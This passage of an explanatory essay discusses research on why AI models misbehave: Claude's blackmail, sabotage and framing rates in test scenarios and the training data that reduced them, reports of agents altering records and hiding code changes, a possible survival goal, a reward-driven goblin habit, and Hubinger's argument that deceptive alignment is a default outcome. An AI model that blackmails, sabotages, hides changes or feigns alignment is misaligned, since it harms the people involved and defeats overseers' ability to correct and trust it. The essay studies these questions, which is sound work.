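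Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model acted on its own and used software tools. To investigate whether this gap explained the model's behavior, researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the pretrained model behind one of them on different data. Both models were pretrained before the scenarios were published, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them. The researchers concluded that the gap was largely responsible for the behavior.

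The table shows some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over three scenarios, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
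| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action had only a small effect, while examples that also explained the reasons had a large one. The advice data worked just as well with far less text, even though the user faced the dilemma and Claude only advised. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

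These results show how to reduce the behavior, but a successful remedy doesn't establish the cause. Good examples might also suppress a habit that a reward had produced. Three other findings bear more directly on the explanation:

- Claude misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name. The researchers think the model was then less likely to act as the character that safety training had taught it, although the rate was also high under the name Claude.
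- Training the pretrained model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment, though the stories did not target blackmail. In a larger experiment that combined stories with documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.
- Reinforcement learning did not undo these improvements, and the models' behavior kept improving during it. It also improved in a model that had not received the extra documents. If the rewards had been encouraging blackmail, we would expect the opposite.

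The last finding is the best evidence against the first two explanations, but training could improve behavior overall even if one part of it encouraged blackmail, as long as other parts discouraged it more strongly. A more direct test would be to remove each suspect part in turn and repeat the post-training several times from the same pretrained model.

Some outside evidence supports the idea that models fall back on pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that removing writing about AI from pretraining made a model choose misaligned actions less often. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a model trained on insecure code with the pretrained model it came from and with the ordinary assistant version. The insecure-code model and the pretrained model assigned about the same probability to a harmful answer, while the assistant assigned it a much lower one. The disposition and its cause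 were different from those in Claude's case, so the result shows that such a reversion can happen, but not that it happened in Claude.

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the argument about Claude's survival goal fails at the second step, because no reward taught the model to blackmail anyone. Claude might still have had a survival goal, since a model playing a fictional AI that wants to survive may pursue survival for as long as it plays the role. The experiments were not designed to rule this out.

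Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But models with similar scores can have different dispositions. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the test and had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations very different from the test, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Later case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe four other kinds of misbehavior by AI agents, including altering records and hiding a change to code.

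OpenAI traced a harmless habit to a reward more directly. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average answer without that personality. The prompt for the personality asked for playful language, which may explain part of the difference. However, in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward for the personality tended to favor answers with these creatures over other answers to the same problem.

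During training, mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had apparently spread beyond the answers that earned the reward. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the sample answers used to train GPT-5.5. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, so a habit that appears in several generations may have arisen only once.

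The evidence for the second step is fairly strong here, although comparing two runs that differed only in whether they used the Nerdy reward would be a cleaner test. But hardly anyone would take the third step and conclude that the model's goal is to talk about goblins.

### Whether one run predicts the next

Even a correct account of one model's goals may not apply to the next model trained with the same recipe. Alignment researchers discuss this problem in terms of path dependence, which is how much the details of training affect the final model's behavior. Hubinger describes two extreme cases.

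When path dependence is high, training runs can produce very different models depending on what each model learned along the way, so the motives of a model from one run are weak evidence about those of a model from another. Hubinger cites the hundred BERTs that scored alike on familiar sentences but differently on new ones, and the common experience that one run of reinforcement learning succeeds while another with the same setup fails.

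With low path dependence, similar runs reach nearly the same simple solution, so the training objective and the network's built-in bias towards certain solutions decide the result. As evidence for this, Hubinger cites grokking, in which a network makes no apparent progress on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact method. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who compared the probability that training finds a particular network with the probability of getting it by drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that perform well. The two probabilities were similar, which suggests that the path training took mattered little. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible.

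Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, list what each case predicts:

| Experiment | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with a new seed | Models behave differently in new situations | Models behave much the same |
| Similar training at another company | The result may be very different | The result is much the same |
| Inspect the model halfway through | A good guide to the final model | A poor guide, since later learning can replace what is there |
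| Intervene early | The effect can last | The effect usually disappears |

High and low path dependence each have advantages for safety. If path dependence is high, a developer can check and correct a model's goals early, while the model is still simple enough to understand. If it is low, a method that works at one company should also work at another.

Hubinger thinks that deceptive alignment is the default outcome whether path dependence is high or low. In the high case, he argues, a model first picks up rough goals, such as going right instead of getting the coin. Once the model understands how its training works, a small change that turns one of these into a long-term goal gives it a reason to do whatever training rewards. Its performance improves at once, and training then stops correcting the goal, because almost any long-term goal would lead to the same good behavior. If this is right,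 reruns could produce models that behave alike but have different goals, depending on which rough goal each had when the change happened.

Hubinger argues that if path dependence is low, training favors simple solutions. A complicated objective takes a lot of information to specify, whereas a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, however simple, and work out the rest by reasoning. Reruns would then produce deceptive models every time. But this reasoning takes extra computation, which he counts in favor of honest models.

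Both arguments assume that training is demanding enough that the model comes to fully understand what its developers want. Hubinger also grants that a model with a simple objective, such as predicting text, could learn the right goal first and would then gain nothing from deception. Whether real models acquire their goals or knowledge of their training first is an empirical question that counting well-behaved reruns can't settle.

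Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the properties in the table go together, but leave this open. The evidence so far suggests that these properties vary by trait. Pretraining runs converged closely in average accuracy and in when they learned grammar, which fits low path dependence. But models from different pretraining runs differed in which harmful requests they refused, and repeating the post-training barely changed this, which fits high path dependence.

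Reinforcement learning may be more path-dependent than pretraining because a model's own behavior determines what it trains on next. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expects this to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. If the repair model happens to ask a few questions early and earns extra points for them, it will ask more and have more chances to earn points that way. Another copy might find a different way to get replies.

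Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that an outcome is hard to change. Another commenter described a small network that trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then continued without it. It learned a different boundary between two classes than a network that never had the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. A simple intervention might reliably produce an outcome that occurs in only one ordinary run in 10¹⁵, too rarely for anyone to see it by changing seeds. The intervention would have to supply log₂(10¹⁵), or about 50, bits of information.

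The commenters disagreed about whether to call this path dependence, because the route hardly matters if only the seed varies. The disagreement disappears once we specify what can vary. Runs with different seeds converge on the common outcome, but that outcome is contingent on nobody making that intervention.

### Convergent and contingent ruin

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a similar distinction to the future of AI as a whole. In a passage quoted in *Contingency*, an essay on what AI researchers can learn from evolutionary biology, he asks whether ruin is convergent, meaning that almost all paths lead to it. He says he is less interested in contingent ruin, which depends on particular events, such as the wrong group building a powerful AI first.

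In one of his examples, an early AI begins to consider how to destroy humanity and nobody notices. He argues that even if people did notice, companies in an arms race might train away the visible signs and carry on. He adds that convergent ruin is not inevitable, but that easy solutions would not prevent it.

*Contingency* replies that even a convergent danger depends on some earlier feature, and that developers may be able to avoid that feature. Someone who wanted to prevent trees could search for tall plants and cut them down, but would fail if they missed even one. It would be more reliable to keep vascular plants from spreading. The essay suggests that a model's awareness of its situation, including whether it is in training, may similarly depend on learning from data that its own actions produce.

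The general point is sound, but this example may not be. Hubinger notes that language models learn many facts about training from machine learning papers, so a model might learn about its own situation partly by reading. Most developers also now use reinforcement learning, which creates the feedback that the essay proposes to avoid. They would lose a lot by giving it up, so even if one developer could avoid this feedback, the whole industry might find it hard to do so.

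Reruns can test part of this dispute. A developer that finds the same dangerous disposition in 100 runs of a training recipe has evidence that the disposition is convergent for that recipe. The developer can then change the recipe to look for an earlier feature that the disposition depends on. But Yudkowsky's claim covers nearly all the recipes people might use, as well as how companies and governments would respond to warning signs, which no company can rerun.

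### From small models to the largest

Full reruns of models with more than one billion weights are rare because they are expensive. Chang and colleagues mention ten runs of a model with seven billion weights, which differed only in their initial weights and each took about 15,000 A100 GPU hours. At that rate, the 59 runs needed to rule out a disposition that appears in one run in twenty would take 885,000 GPU hours, or about 37 days on a thousand GPUs. A large developer could afford this. But the compute needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a single run of a model with a hundred times as many weights and ten times as much text would take about 15 million GPU hours.

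Conclusions about the largest models therefore depend on extrapolating from small ones, and contingency may shrink or grow with scale. For one of Chang and colleagues' data recipes, the difference in correlation between shared and separate pretraining runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion.

These three numbers can't support a forecast. The difference would reach zero at about 170 billion weights if it kept falling with each doubling in size as it did between the two larger models, but at about 19 trillion if it fell at the average rate between the smallest and the largest. It might also level off.

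There is a mathematical reason to expect some convergence. A language model's average loss on text can be written as

L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where p is the true distribution of the next token, q is the model's prediction, H(p) is the unpredictability that no model can remove, and D is the divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare seeds. Better models have a smaller D. If two models both brought it to zero, their predictions would be identical wherever such text occurs. Consistent with this, the larger models in that study became more alike late in training, while the smallest did not. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* also reports that standard image classifiers differ in their scores on a particular test set but very little in their accuracy on the wider population of images it came from.

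The argument is weakest for the situations that matter most for judging an AI system's goals. A scene in which an AI agent could blackmail its supervisor contributes almost nothing to the average loss on ordinary text, so two models that predict text very well could treat it differently. Post-training also has an objective other than predicting text, and different models may meet that objective in different ways.

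Other evidence suggests that contingency can grow with model size. The larger version of BERT varied more in quality between fine-tuning runs than the smaller one did. In Zhao and colleagues' question-forming task, the six-layer networks varied more between seeds than the three-layer ones, most of which had learned neither rule. Goals may also vary more in larger models. A model that can't plan can't have different long-term plans in different runs, so reruns of small models may show no variation in a trait because none of them is capable of it.

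Developers can avoid part of this problem by forking a large model after pretraining, much as Kutasov and colleagues did with Claude. This tests how post-training affects a model capable of the behavior in question, at a small fraction of the cost of a full rerun. But a disposition found in every copy could be an accident of the pretraining run they share, and the developer would need at least one more pretraining run to find out.
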